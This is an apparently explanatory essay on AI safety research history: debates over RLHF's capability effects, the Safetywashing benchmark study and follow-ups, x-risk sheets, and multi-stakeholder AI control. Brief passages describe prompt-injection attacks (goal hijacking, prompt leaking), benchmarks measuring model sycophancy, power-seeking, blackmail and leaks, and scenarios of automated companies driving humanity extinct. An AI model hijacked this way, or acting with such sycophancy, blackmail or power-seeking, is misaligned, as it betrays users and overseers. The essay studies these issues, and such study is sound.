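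Neither man had good data. Christiano's 1% is an average over many researchers, and a single project with an enormous effect could easily exceed it. Hendrycks believed that InstructGPT was such a project. But Hendrycks also had to show that RLHF caused ChatGPT's success, and Christiano thought ChatGPT created so much excitement because OpenAI let anyone use it for free. Anthropic had trained a very similar conversational system much earlier and used it for research with almost no publicity, even though it believed that demonstrations would help it raise money. Christiano called this a reasonable model of good behavior. He wanted critics to object to companies generating hype for their own advantage, not to safety research that makes a product work better.

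Altman's interview partly supports Christiano. When asked why ChatGPT had surprised people, Altman said he didn't know, and pointed out that OpenAI had already offered the model through its API, the service that gives software developers access to its models. If so, the free chat window explains part of the public reaction. It can't explain all of it, because people might not have enjoyed chatting with a model that hadn't learned to follow instructions.

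The two came closer to agreeing on the first of the 2022 objections. Christiano was fairly sympathetic to the view that researchers shouldn't build bigger models faster just to study safety problems sooner. He said OpenAI's and Anthropic's arguments for doing so had not persuaded him, though he did not think the question was close to settled. He argued that much of the benefit of studying such a model today comes from easy discoveries that someone could make just as well later.

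Another commenter told Christiano that people concerned about safety had produced some of the most valuable ideas in AI, and cited his early work on human feedback as a prime example. Christiano replied that the field overrates clever ideas and underrates spending money on larger models. He thought that if safety-minded people had sped up AI, it was mostly by training GPT-3 at OpenAI, which was a deliberate advance in capabilities and therefore not an externality.

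### Would someone else have developed RLHF?

Later that month, in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his decision to work on the method between 2017 and 2020. He was not persuaded that the research had done more harm than good. He also warned against treating progress in RLHF as progress in alignment, since research helps alignment only if it addresses a real alignment problem.

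He argued that RLHF was not very important to companies' profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT, which the commenter thought differed from GPT-3 almost only in its use of RLHF. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as roughly $10 billion of investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, and credited most of that effect to RLHF.

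Another participant in the discussion doubted that the world would have gone long without RLHF. John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, so he would probably have invented RLHF or something equally good himself.

The $10 billion figure is a guess about the size of ChatGPT's effect. How much of that effect to blame on RLHF research depends on how much later something similar would have appeared without the research. If the delay would have been six months, the research brought some investment forward by six months, which is a much smaller effect than creating the investment. The best argument for not worrying about capabilities, according to *Project Proposal*, also assumed a delay of about six months. This argument is fair for one advance, but if everyone relies on it, each of a long series of advances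 comes a little earlier.

### A test of safety benchmarks

In 2023 Hendrycks and Christiano argued about which kinds of safety research come with extra capabilities. In *Safetywashing*, published at NeurIPS 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to answer a related question with data. Hendrycks had the idea for the study, and most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit he directs. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting an improvement in capabilities as an improvement in safety.

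They first needed a single number for how capable each model was. They tested 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then combined the benchmarks into a weighted sum:

Capabilities score of model *i* = *B*ᵢ₁*w*₁ + *B*ᵢ₂*w*₂ + … + *B*ᵢ₁₂*w*₁₂

Here *B*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s rescaled score on benchmark *j*, and *w*ⱼ is that benchmark's weight. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, finds the weights that spread the models' overall scores as far apart as possible. Benchmarks that rise and fall together get most of the weight. The resulting score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' benchmark scores. It ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

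Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order. They arranged every safety benchmark so that higher was safer, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety. The ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues called any correlation below 40% low.

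| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Accuracy and calibration together | 95.5% |
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, used in oversight research | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Misleading language puzzles | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
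| Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 62.1% |
| Calibration error | Calibration alone | 20.1% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

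About half the benchmarks Ren and colleagues tested correlated highly with capabilities. A developer could therefore train a larger model, see its truthfulness and alignment scores rise, and announce a safety advance without having done any safety research. They thought researchers had reasons to do something similar when applying for grants, and noted that work by a famous safety team tends to count as safety work whatever it contains.

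The results support some of what Hendrycks and Mazeika had said in 2022. Scores for pleasing users rise with capabilities, and truthfulness, as TruthfulQA measures it, is mostly accuracy. But the results count against the proposal to teach models human values, at least in its simplest form. ETHICS, which Hendrycks had helped create, was one of the benchmarks most closely tied to capabilities. More capable models know more about morality, as they do about other subjects, but they did worse on MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test, which measure how models behave.

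More capable models did better on robustness benchmarks that used misleading puzzles or altered sentences, but they were no better at resisting jailbreaks. Christiano had said that useful robustness research also improves general capabilities, and Hendrycks had said that most research on deliberate attacks doesn't, so each was right about some of the benchmarks.

The two measures of calibration show how much can depend on a formula. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the truth, counted as 1 if its answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better, and it splits into two parts:

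Brier score = (calibration error)² + refinement

If a model always states the same confidence *c* and is right with probability *p*, the calibration part of its Brier score is (*p* − *c*)² and the refinement part is *p*(1 − *p*). A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time but states 80% confidence scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The second model gets the better score despite being less well calibrated, because its higher accuracy lowers the refinement term. Ren and colleagues recommended using calibration error alone, which had almost no connection with capabilities.

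"Safetywashing" argued that as companies spend more on computing power, problems that shrink with scale will mostly be solved without safety research, so safety researchers should work on those that persist or get worse. It asked the designers of new safety benchmarks to report the correlation with capabilities and to keep it low if they could. It also harshly criticized "alignment theory", by which it meant long chains of verbal argument about how deep learning will behave. For most topics it listed plausible arguments on both sides, and it found that such arguments were poor at predicting which benchmarks would correlate with capabilities.

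### What a correlation cannot show

A high correlation doesn't mean that capability causes safety. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the forum post in which Ren and colleagues summarized their results, pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and also to have had more safety training, so capability and safety would rise together even if neither affected the other. The commenter added that someone could artificially lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with unusual safety training. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations shouldn't be read as causal, but described them as a practical starting point for guessing which problems will persist as models grow. The researcher thought they made most sense among models trained in similar ways.

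The sample was also small, at 26 models. If the models were independent, a measured correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to nearly 70%. But eight of them are Qwen models of different sizes, so they are not independent. The difference between QuALITY and the jailbreak tests is therefore solid, but the sample is too small to reliably separate "low" correlations from "moderate" ones.

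Correlations of rankings also ignore how safe the models are. If every model in a sample gives dangerous advice, but the more capable ones do so slightly less often, the correlation could be 100%. Researchers who then relied on scale to solve the problem might wait a very long time, particularly if they wanted several nines of reliability. Ren and colleagues acknowledged that a benchmark on which all models score about the same offers little opportunity for safetywashing, even if its correlation is high.

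Some of the benchmarks were never meant as safety scores. Ren and colleagues judged research on scalable oversight, the supervision of AI that knows more than its supervisors, partly by QuALITY and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPQA's creators hoped its difficulty would make it useful for experiments on how people can get truthful answers from such an AI. The relevant result in those experiments is how often the person ends up with the right answer. A more capable model will answer more of the questions by itself, but that does not show whether the supervision worked.

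The most important limitation is that Ren and colleagues compared models, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika had asked researchers to compare methods. A new method can raise a score far above the trend even on a benchmark that usually follows capabilities, as the invented method B did. Ren and colleagues acknowledged that the Brier score can fairly compare calibration methods on a single model, but they didn't trust researchers to keep to such comparisons. In earlier work on robustness to corrupted images, some researchers had proposed metrics that controlled for capabilities, and later papers gradually stopped using them.

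The study did not cover anomaly detection, trojans and transparency, three of the topics Hendrycks had defended against Christiano in 2023, because they had no well-established benchmarks. No correlation could settle their argument over RLHF either, because it was about whether a piece of research had changed the speed of AI development.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers tested newer models, many of them agents that use software tools. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models turn to dangerous actions and found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between safety and general capability. It used scores from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to measure capability, whereas Ren and colleagues had classified that leaderboard as a test of alignment. Both choices are defensible, because users reward a model for being clever as well as for doing what they asked, which makes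 capability and alignment hard to separate.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four safety benchmarks for agents, using up to 22 models. It compared capability, measured by two knowledge tests, with three kinds of behavior. More capable models were better at completing ordinary tasks (a correlation of +0.60) and somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Capability was almost uncorrelated with resistance to jailbreaks (+0.08). Adding models, for a total of about 40, moved the last two correlations to −0.16 and +0.34, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

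They found that correlations varied even more in smaller samples. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's behavior are safe. Among the first nine models, the ability to recognize harmless records correlated at 0.85 with scores on a general knowledge test. Among 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. The choice of metric also mattered. On R-Judge's standard metric, a program that always answers "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models, all of which could tell safe from unsafe to some extent. A researcher who follows the advice to report a capabilities correlation could therefore report very different correlations depending on the models and the metric.

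Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, testing 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that reasoning and knowledge tests ranked models similarly, which supports the decision to summarize capabilities in one score. Safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often ranked models differently. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly, positively or negatively, with capability benchmarks than with other tests of their own kind.

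One of their examples is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ tracked scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other tests of bias. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ was often the only bias result companies reported with new commercial models. Ren and colleagues had already warned about a version of BBQ in which the text does give the answer, because developers were presenting scores on it as evidence of safety.

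Desai and colleagues also found that two benchmarks were more likely to agree if they shared a scoring method, such as having a language model grade the answers, than if they shared a subject. Scoring method may therefore explain part of the gap in the 2024 results between jailbreak benchmarks and the safety benchmarks that correlated most strongly with the capabilities score. All 12 of the ordinary benchmarks in that score had fixed right answers, as did several of those safety benchmarks, while researchers need some kind of judge to decide whether a jailbreak has worked. Scoring method can't explain all of the gap, because MT-Bench uses a language model as judge and still had a correlation of 78.7%.

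These studies all found that a model's capability is a good guide to what it knows but a poor guide to how it will behave. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, reports that safety-specific training made agents much less vulnerable than greater capability alone would predict. Hendrycks and Mazeika had asked for this kind of gain.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), a paper by other researchers, used the 2024 study's code and data to choose nine benchmarks that were hard to improve through capabilities alone. Most of the nine had little correlation with one another. The online version of Hendrycks's textbook also has a section on capabilities externalities, *Safety and General Capabilities*. This helps explain how students come across the idea, but since Hendrycks wrote the textbook, it is not evidence that anyone else was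 convinced.

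## 2020 to 2026: Asking authors to write about the risks of their work

Asking authors to describe in words what could go wrong takes less work than running experiments to measure how a method affects capabilities, and computer scientists had proposed it before any of the papers on existential risk appeared. In March 2018 Brent Hecht and colleagues in the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, published *It's Time to Do Something*. They complained that computing papers usually describe the good a technology might do and leave out the harm, and they wanted peer reviewers to require both. Reviewers would hold a paper back until its authors had disclosed its possible harms, but would not reject it because of them.

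Critch and Krueger shared the complaint, and in ARCHES they wrote a "consideration of side effects" for every research direction, which shows what such a disclosure could look like. They also quoted an argument by Jason Matheny (2007) that helps explain why disclosure might need a rule. Matheny called extinction risks market failures, because a person who pays to reduce one gets no perceptible benefit in return, and he concluded that human survival may require deliberate policies. An author who spends a day describing the dangers of a new method is in much the same position. But Critch and Krueger were discussing whole fields, which is easier than being candid about one's own result while reviewers are deciding whether to accept it.

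### The 2020 experiment at NeurIPS

NeurIPS tried a version of the idea in 2020 by requiring every paper to include a broader impact statement covering the work's ethical aspects and future consequences for society, good and bad. The organizers announced the requirement before ARCHES appeared, so ARCHES cannot have caused it. Hecht and colleagues are a more plausible influence because their work came first, but the timing alone doesn't prove that they influenced it.

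Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) sorted the consequences that authors mentioned in a sample of the statements, and found that the main subjects included bias, privacy, labor and the environment. Ashurst and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all the papers at the conference and concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives, clearer guidance on what to write, and more open discussion of the results. NeurIPS had already replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021. One question was whether authors had discussed potential negative effects on society, and most of the others concerned proofs, data and experiments.

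Language researchers have a similar form. Bakagianni, Randl and colleagues (2025) completed one, *Responsible NLP Checklist*, for a paper on summarizing food safety documents. Readers can see each answer, marked yes, no or not applicable, and any question the authors skipped. This is more open than a form only reviewers see, but readers learn from a "yes" only that the paper contains a discussion somewhere.

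### The x-risk sheet

None of these forms asked specifically about existential risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote one that did, the x-risk sheet, and published it as an appendix to their 2022 paper. The sheet has 15 questions, seven of which need a written answer. The appendix also includes a reason for each question, five completed examples and a template that authors could paste into their own papers.

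| No. | Question, in brief | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How should the work reduce existential risk from advanced AI? | Text |
| 2 | Which hazards, vulnerabilities or failures does it affect directly? | Text |
| 3 | Which contributing factors does it affect indirectly? | Text |
| 4 | In what future scenario could it prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life, or otherwise do great good? | Text |
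| 5 | Are the results fragile, for instance because nobody has tested them on leading-edge tasks or models? | Box |
| 6 | Is it implausible that any practical system could ever do this task markedly better than people? | Box |
| 7 | Does the approach strongly depend on handcrafted features, expert supervision or human reliability? | Box |
| 8 | Does it strongly trade off against general capabilities or economic value? | Box |
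| 9 | How does it improve safety more than general capabilities? | Text |
| 10 | How might it hasten general capabilities or existential risks? | Text |
| 11 | Does it advance a task that capabilities researchers already work on? | Box |
| 12 | Does it help with general goals such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning or planning? | Box |
| 13 | In people, does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict this skill? | Box |
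| 14 | Does it improve safety along with, or as a result of, other capabilities? | Box |
| 15 | What else needs clarifying, and what is uncertain? | Text |

Questions 1 to 8 cover how the work might shape future AI systems, and questions 9 to 14 cover the balance between safety and capabilities. A tick in any box is a warning sign. Hendrycks and Mazeika did not combine the ticks into a score, and they told authors that no single answer determines whether a paper helps.

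The warning in Question 6 is about whether the research will still matter once AI reaches human level. If people already do a task about as well as any practical system could, human-level AI will more or less solve the problem, and earlier work on it will have made little difference.

Question 7 draws on the "Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that methods that use more computing power tend to overtake methods that build in human expertise. It also draws on Gilb's law: "Any system which depends on human reliability is unreliable." A researcher working on RLHF would probably have to tick the box for this question, because the reward comes from people's judgments.

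Question 8 is about competitive pressure, which tempts companies to leave out a safety method if it makes a product slower, less accurate or less profitable. Hendrycks and Mazeika treated a tick here as evidence that the method isn't viable unless firm regulations require it.

For question 13, they used people as a stand-in for future AI, since people were the general intelligences they could observe. If people who are good at abstract problems, or who stayed longer in education, do much better at a skill, a more capable model will probably do better at it too. A paper that improves that skill may then be capabilities research presented as safety research. The comparison is rough, because a model's strengths can differ greatly from a person's. Two years later, Ren and colleagues calculated such correlations from models' own scores, which gives authors a more direct way to answer the question.

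The sheet's designers considered it essential to measure a method's effect on both safety and general capabilities, and they told researchers to do so in the body of the paper. But none of the sheet's 15 questions requires a number. For question 9 they invited authors to give "a sketch, overview, or case", so an author can complete the whole form without running an experiment.

### A completed sheet, step by step

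The most instructive of the five examples is about adversarial training, a method from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, by Madry and colleagues. During training, a program makes whatever small change to each image, within a fixed limit, most increases the network's error, and the network learns from the altered images. The method became a standard baseline for robustness research.

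In their answer to question 1, Hendrycks and Mazeika linked these images to existential risk because they worried that a powerful AI could exploit errors in a model of human values. Training that model to withstand attack should leave fewer errors to exploit. They conceded that the usual measure of how far an image has changed might be irrelevant to such a model, but thought the general method could still apply "given a suitable distance metric".

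This condition is the weakest part of the answer. A program can easily measure how far apart two images are by comparing them pixel by pixel, but nobody has an equally simple measure of the distance between two plans for running a company, so it is unclear which altered plans the attacking program should be allowed to try.

They answer the next three questions briefly. They say the work directly affects proxy misspecification and proxy gaming. Indirectly, it adds a layer to defense in depth, makes monitoring tools harder to fool, lowers the cost of safety features, and improves safety culture by giving researchers something to measure. In their scenario for question 4, an AI with significant power over people's lives exploits an error of this kind.

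Of the next four boxes, they ticked 6 and 8. They did not explain why they ticked 6. One likely reason is that people define the correct answer for an altered image, which leaves a machine little room to outperform them. They ticked 8 because adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, takes longer and is harder to implement, so most companies that classify images don't use it. They hoped that further research would reduce these drawbacks.

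In answering question 9, they used the same facts in the method's favor. They argued that adversarial training clearly improves the balance between safety and capabilities because it makes a network safer and less accurate. This is correct by their definition, but a method can have an excellent balance and still protect nobody if it makes a product so much worse that nobody will deploy it. A method would do best on the sheet as a whole if it left capabilities roughly unchanged, because it would avoid both the warning about competition and the warnings about externalities.

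For question 10, they mentioned that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve pretrained language models. They still left boxes 11 to 14 empty, explaining under question 15 that this improvement was a one-off and not part of the paper.

### How much the answers depend on who gives them

The other four sheets cover a set of text adventure games for testing whether agents behave morally (Jiminy Cricket), methods for training anomaly detectors (Outlier Exposure) and finding trojans (Neural Cleanse), and the theorem by Turner and colleagues about power-seeking. They contain some candid admissions. For example, the sheet on trojans raises the possibility that a reliable detector would make armies trust AI more and so encourage its use in weapons.

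They also show how much discretion the form leaves to a sympathetic author. The researchers had modified a popular software library to generate text more efficiently so that the Jiminy Cricket experiments would run in reasonable time. Hendrycks and Mazeika reported under question 10 that this "contributes to general capabilities research". Question 12 lists efficiency among its general goals, but they left that box empty because other tools already offered similar speedups. The reasoning may be sound, but it is close to the familiar excuse that someone else would soon make the same advance.

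Similarly, people had labeled the morality of the actions in all 25 games by hand. Question 7 covers handcrafted features and expert supervision, but its box was left unticked on the grounds that the methods don't depend on human reliability once they are running. A less sympathetic assessor could have ticked both boxes.

The sheet on power-seeking has the least self-criticism. Hendrycks and Mazeika included question 10 to make authors argue against their own work, and here the whole answer is "N/A". A theorem is unlikely to speed up AI much, but a developer could conceivably use a formal account of power to build agents that are better at getting it. A sentence on why that was unlikely would have been more useful than "N/A".

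Hendrycks, Mazeika and their collaborators wrote two of the five papers. Other teams wrote the remaining three, and Hendrycks and Mazeika worked out a connection to existential risk for those after publication. In the sheet on trojans, they wrote "we also seek to improve safety culture" on another team's behalf. The examples demonstrate well how to fill in the form, but they don't show what a researcher without an interest in existential risk would write, or whether writing it would lead that researcher to change anything.

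### Prizes for discussing existential risk

In the year's other attempt to get authors to write about existential risk, the NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop, whose organizers included Hendrycks, offered $100,000 in prizes. According to the ML Safety Newsletter, half was for the best papers and half for papers that discussed how they related to reducing "catastrophic or existential risks from AI". To qualify for the second half, authors had to engage with existing arguments for existential risk or with strategies to reduce it. The organizers believed theirs was the first workshop at a leading machine learning conference to discuss such risks explicitly.

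The workshop took its topics from the four areas of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, and the organizers referred participants to that paper for background. Submissions closed on 30 September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, so the entries show what researchers would write before the public took much interest.

More than 100 papers got in, and ten won best-paper awards. An equal split would have given each winner $5,000. Two of the winning teams described their work publicly:

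- University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop* describes a paper by Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate on side effects in reinforcement learning. They penalized an agent according to specially designed measures of its impact, so that it could finish its task without doing unnecessary damage. This is the problem of the cleaning robot and the vase.
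- AE Studio's *Large Language Model Misbehavior is Dangerous* describes a paper on attacking language models with simple text. In goal hijacking, an attacker gets a model to abandon its instructions and follow the attacker's. In prompt leaking, the attacker gets it to reveal them. The company warned that people without much technical skill could do both.

Both papers deal with faults that researchers could study in the systems of 2022, as *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* had encouraged. Neither announcement mentions the $50,000 for discussing existential risk or describes an analysis written to win it. AE Studio, a software consultancy, wrote that its mission now included paying close attention to the existential risk from misaligned artificial general intelligence, and that it might contribute to neglected ways of reducing that risk. It did not say that the workshop had prompted this.

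The prizes avoided one weakness of the NeurIPS statement because entry was optional, so authors with nothing to say did not have to write anything. They also attracted people who had already chosen to submit to a safety workshop. The sum was modest for the time. The same issue of the ML Safety Newsletter advertised $625,000 for building models that forecast world events, more than 12 times as much as for explaining how a paper bears on human survival.

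### Box-ticking and safety stories

Forecasting also gave critics of the x-risk sheet their main example. A 2022 paper on predicting world events with neural networks, which Hendrycks and Mazeika helped write, ended with a completed sheet. In it, the authors argued that better forecasts could help political leaders make decisions in an increasingly complex world, and so help humanity cope with the turbulence AI would bring.

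One critic of the x-risk sheet had spent about two years building a forecasting platform and a set of questions about AI, then stopped after concluding that the work hardly mattered for alignment. The critic thought the sheet showed that almost any AI paper can be given a story in which it reduces existential risk, whether or not it does. The critic compared it to the safety questionnaires that psychology students complete before running a study. Most students did what they had already planned and adjusted their answers just before the deadline, while a conscientious few used the form to prove how diligent they were. The critic expected that requiring many researchers to fill in x-risk sheets would lead to more safetywashing, because people with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to claim that their work helped.

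The completed examples partly support this objection. Hendrycks and Mazeika supplied long lists of possible answers to questions 2 and 3, from "treacherous turns" to "whistleblowers", and several of their own answers are little more than selections from those lists. Their scenario for the trojan paper starts with trojans in self-driving cars, which could kill a few people, and within two sentences moves to attackers tricking a drug design service into designing biological weapons. Each step is possible, but an author could link a great many other papers to disasters in the same way.

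Someone who worked for Hendrycks replied that people would exploit any format, and that a questionnaire is harder to exploit than conversation or blog posts. Researchers were already telling funders that their papers helped with safety. With a sheet, they have to commit to one explanation for every audience, which critics can challenge point by point. A team whose paper is mostly about capabilities would have to admit it or defend a contorted argument in public. Without the sheet, the forecasting researchers would have made the same claim informally, and the critic would have had nothing specific to call unconvincing.

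The defender also conceded that requiring a sheet from every paper at every conference would be somewhat worrying, and thought it better to require one only from researchers who want AI safety funding or who claim that their paper is about safety. This limit largely deals with the fear that the form would push uninterested researchers into making safety claims. It also fits Hendrycks and Mazeika's purpose for the sheet, which was to help people analyze safety papers.

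However, the reply depends on somebody checking the answers. A reviewer can see whether an author has filled in question 4, but can't test whether better forecasts would prevent a war. The claim on the sheet that is easiest to check is that a method improves safety more than general capabilities. Authors would have found it harder to support that claim with just a story if the sheet had required them to report measurements of both.

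### What the large conferences ask

The big conferences kept asking about harm in general and did not adopt the x-risk sheet. In 2025 NeurIPS still required its checklist and rejected papers without it before review. Authors had to state whether they had discussed both positive and negative effects on society, and justify their answer. ICML required an impact statement, but told authors that for many papers it would be enough to use a stock sentence saying that the work may have many consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors to follow a code of ethics and encouraged them to add an optional ethics statement of up to a page.

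By offering a sentence that authors can paste in, ICML comes close to officially letting them treat the impact statement as a formality. But readers are at least spared made-up accounts of a paper's impact, and a long statement stands out more when its author could have pasted in two lines.

The NeurIPS guidance differs most from what Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted in its treatment of general methods. Under the guidance, authors should point out a harmful use if their work leads to it directly, for example if a better image generator could produce deepfakes for disinformation. They don't need to mention that a general method for training neural networks could help someone build a deepfake generator faster. This is a sensible way to avoid thousands of identical paragraphs. But Hendrycks and Mazeika were worried about exactly the kind of research that makes all of AI more powerful, so question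 12 of their x-risk sheet includes "optimization" and "efficiency" among its general goals. Their sheet would not apply to such a method either, unless its author presented it as safety research.

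## 2020 to 2026: Risks from many AI systems and many stakeholders

An x-risk sheet is one team's account of one method, so it can miss harm that comes from many systems acting together, each of which may look harmless to the people who built it. Critch and Krueger thought AI safety research had a similar gap, because most of it was about getting one system to do what one person wants. They found that only one of the five earlier agendas, by Russell and colleagues, touched on systems with several stakeholders, in its section on law and ethics. They argued in ARCHES that aligning one system with one person would not be enough to keep humanity safe.

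### The multiplicity thesis

They understood why researchers start with one person and one system. An AI that drove humanity extinct would plainly not have done what people wanted, and getting a system to do what even one person wants is hard enough. But they didn't expect such a simple arrangement to last, for four reasons:

- Outsiders will see how much a powerful system can do and try to own it or share control of it.
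- Its creators may disagree about how to use it, especially if they never settled the question because they weren't sure the project would succeed.
- The creators can make money by selling copies.
- Other research groups will want to build something similar.

The "multiplicity thesis" is their prediction that these incentives will appear soon after people learn to direct a single powerful system effectively. The incentives to sell and imitate were clear by 2026, when several companies offered comparable models and one company could run tens of thousands of agents at once. But the thesis doesn't establish how dangerous a world of many systems would be.

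An optimist would expect people to manage by ordinary, non-technical means. Governments agreed to phase out CFCs, and the engineers who maintain the internet's protocols have no formal hierarchy and work by "rough consensus and running code". A pessimist would point to 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading programs contributed to a sudden stock market "flash crash", or to the First World War, in which generals had machine guns and poison gas but outdated tactics. (Critch had himself worked as an algorithmic stock trader.)

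Critch and Krueger added a thought experiment in which, ten years from now, half of humanity can think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might advance quickly, but polluting industries might speed up too, and people might try to seize power while institutions were still adjusting. The example is useful because everyone in it is pursuing their own aims, so alignment is not the problem.

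They made what they called a value judgment, that it is wise to work out the technical problems of many people delegating to many AI systems before the world becomes so unstable that people need the answers. They didn't predict which side would be right. The precaution is reasonable, but it leaves open how much of the preparation is work for computer scientists and how much for diplomats and lawyers.

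### Sharing the off switch

Direction 25, "shareable execution control", would give each stakeholder control over some part of how a system runs. Suppose the Alpha Institute worries about the risks the Beta Institute might take with a new technology. Alpha could let Beta control some of Alpha's use of the technology in exchange for similar control over Beta's. Each would then have less reason to race, and neither could easily take a risk that only it found acceptable. Critch and Krueger compared this to a hiring committee, which usually rejects a candidate if one member is strongly opposed.

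The simplest form of shared control is a computer that runs only after several people have entered their passwords. Secure multi-party computation, a branch of cryptography, lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their data. Stakeholders who don't want to rely on cryptography alone might split a trained system into components and each keep one.

Critch and Krueger left open whether one stakeholder should be able to shut a system down or whether all of them should have to agree. In a hypothetical example, five stakeholders check a system every day and judge it independently. Each has a 60% chance of noticing and voting to stop it if it is dangerous, and a 1% chance of voting to stop it by mistake if it is safe.

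| Votes needed | Chance of stopping a dangerous system | Chance of stopping a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99% | 4.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 68% | 0.001% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | Almost zero |

If one vote is enough to shut the system down, the stakeholders will shut down a safe system about once every 20 days. Critch and Krueger warned that sharing a system may not be worthwhile if the partners keep turning it off. The table's figures also depend on the stakeholders judging independently. Critch and Krueger had reason to doubt that they would, since they listed groupthink and collusion among the dangers of governing AI together.

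Shared control has another drawback if society comes to depend on the system, because anyone able to shut it down could threaten to do so. They wanted the power to shut it down to be revocable and held only by trustworthy institutions. They also saw this risk as a general argument against building systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm.

### Jobs that no machine would take over

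Direction 29, "human-compatible equilibria", is about whether people can keep a place in an economy of machines. Critch and Krueger illustrated the problem with Alice, a business owner who writes a blog to attract clients. Her competitors hire firms that specialize in search rankings, so she hires one to design her blog's layout. When she falls behind again, she lets the firm choose her headlines, and eventually it writes every post. Alice gives up the writing without being forced to, because at each step she does better by handing over more of the work.

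AI could replace people in the same way, because it may be faster or make better decisions. It may also be easier to trust, since a computer can produce a record of its internal processes and a person can't.

Critch and Krueger used Moshe Tennenholtz's idea of a "program equilibrium" to make the question precise. Two players each write a program to play a game for them. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player, after seeing the other's program, would want to replace her own. In the more familiar Nash equilibrium, neither player wants to change her strategy. A program equilibrium also removes the incentive to replace the decision-maker, as happened to Alice.

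Let *H* be a person, *Q* an AI system, and *P* a program that models the person's decisions. For a given game, (*H*, *P*, *Q*) is a human-compatible equilibrium if

1. *P* and *Q* are in program equilibrium, and
2. the way *P* plays against *Q* is an excellent prediction of how *H* plays against *Q*.

Critch had already shown that programs can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Each program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate. The programs could get stuck reasoning about each other's reasoning forever, but a generalization of Löb's theorem in logic avoids this loop. Critch and Krueger hoped that AI systems could use models of people in a similar way, so that a machine economy wouldn't exclude humans just because nobody could prove them trustworthy.

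One trivial solution is a game that rewards only players verified as human. Laws that reserve certain jobs for licensed people are somewhat similar. But a human-compatible equilibrium protects a person only in that game, and a company may be able to move its business to one without that protection. The research could also backfire by helping people build networks of machines that cooperate very stably with one another but badly with humans.

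### Would well-aligned assistants be enough?

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) retells the autonomous-corporation scenario from ARCHES in several versions. Software replaces the managers first in one version and the engineers first in another, while in a third, banks automate to keep up with their customers. Humanity dies out in every version, because competition rewards faster production whoever automates first. The optimistic view got its most thorough defense after this was published, also in 2021.

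Critch called such a process "robust" and "agent-agnostic", meaning that it tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps. For example, if one person in a group walking to a restaurant wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up, and it hardly matters who leads. He argued that aligning or shutting down one company's AI might likewise leave the larger process intact. His stories explain the idea well, but they aren't independent evidence for it, because he chose how each one ended.

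Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, objected that the companies in these stories were misaligned in the ordinary sense. An aligned company would also automate and compete, but would use its profits as its owners wished. If oxygen were running out, its AI would work as hard to secure oxygen for people as electricity for factories. Kosoy added that people who could align individual AI systems could have those systems design better ways to cooperate.

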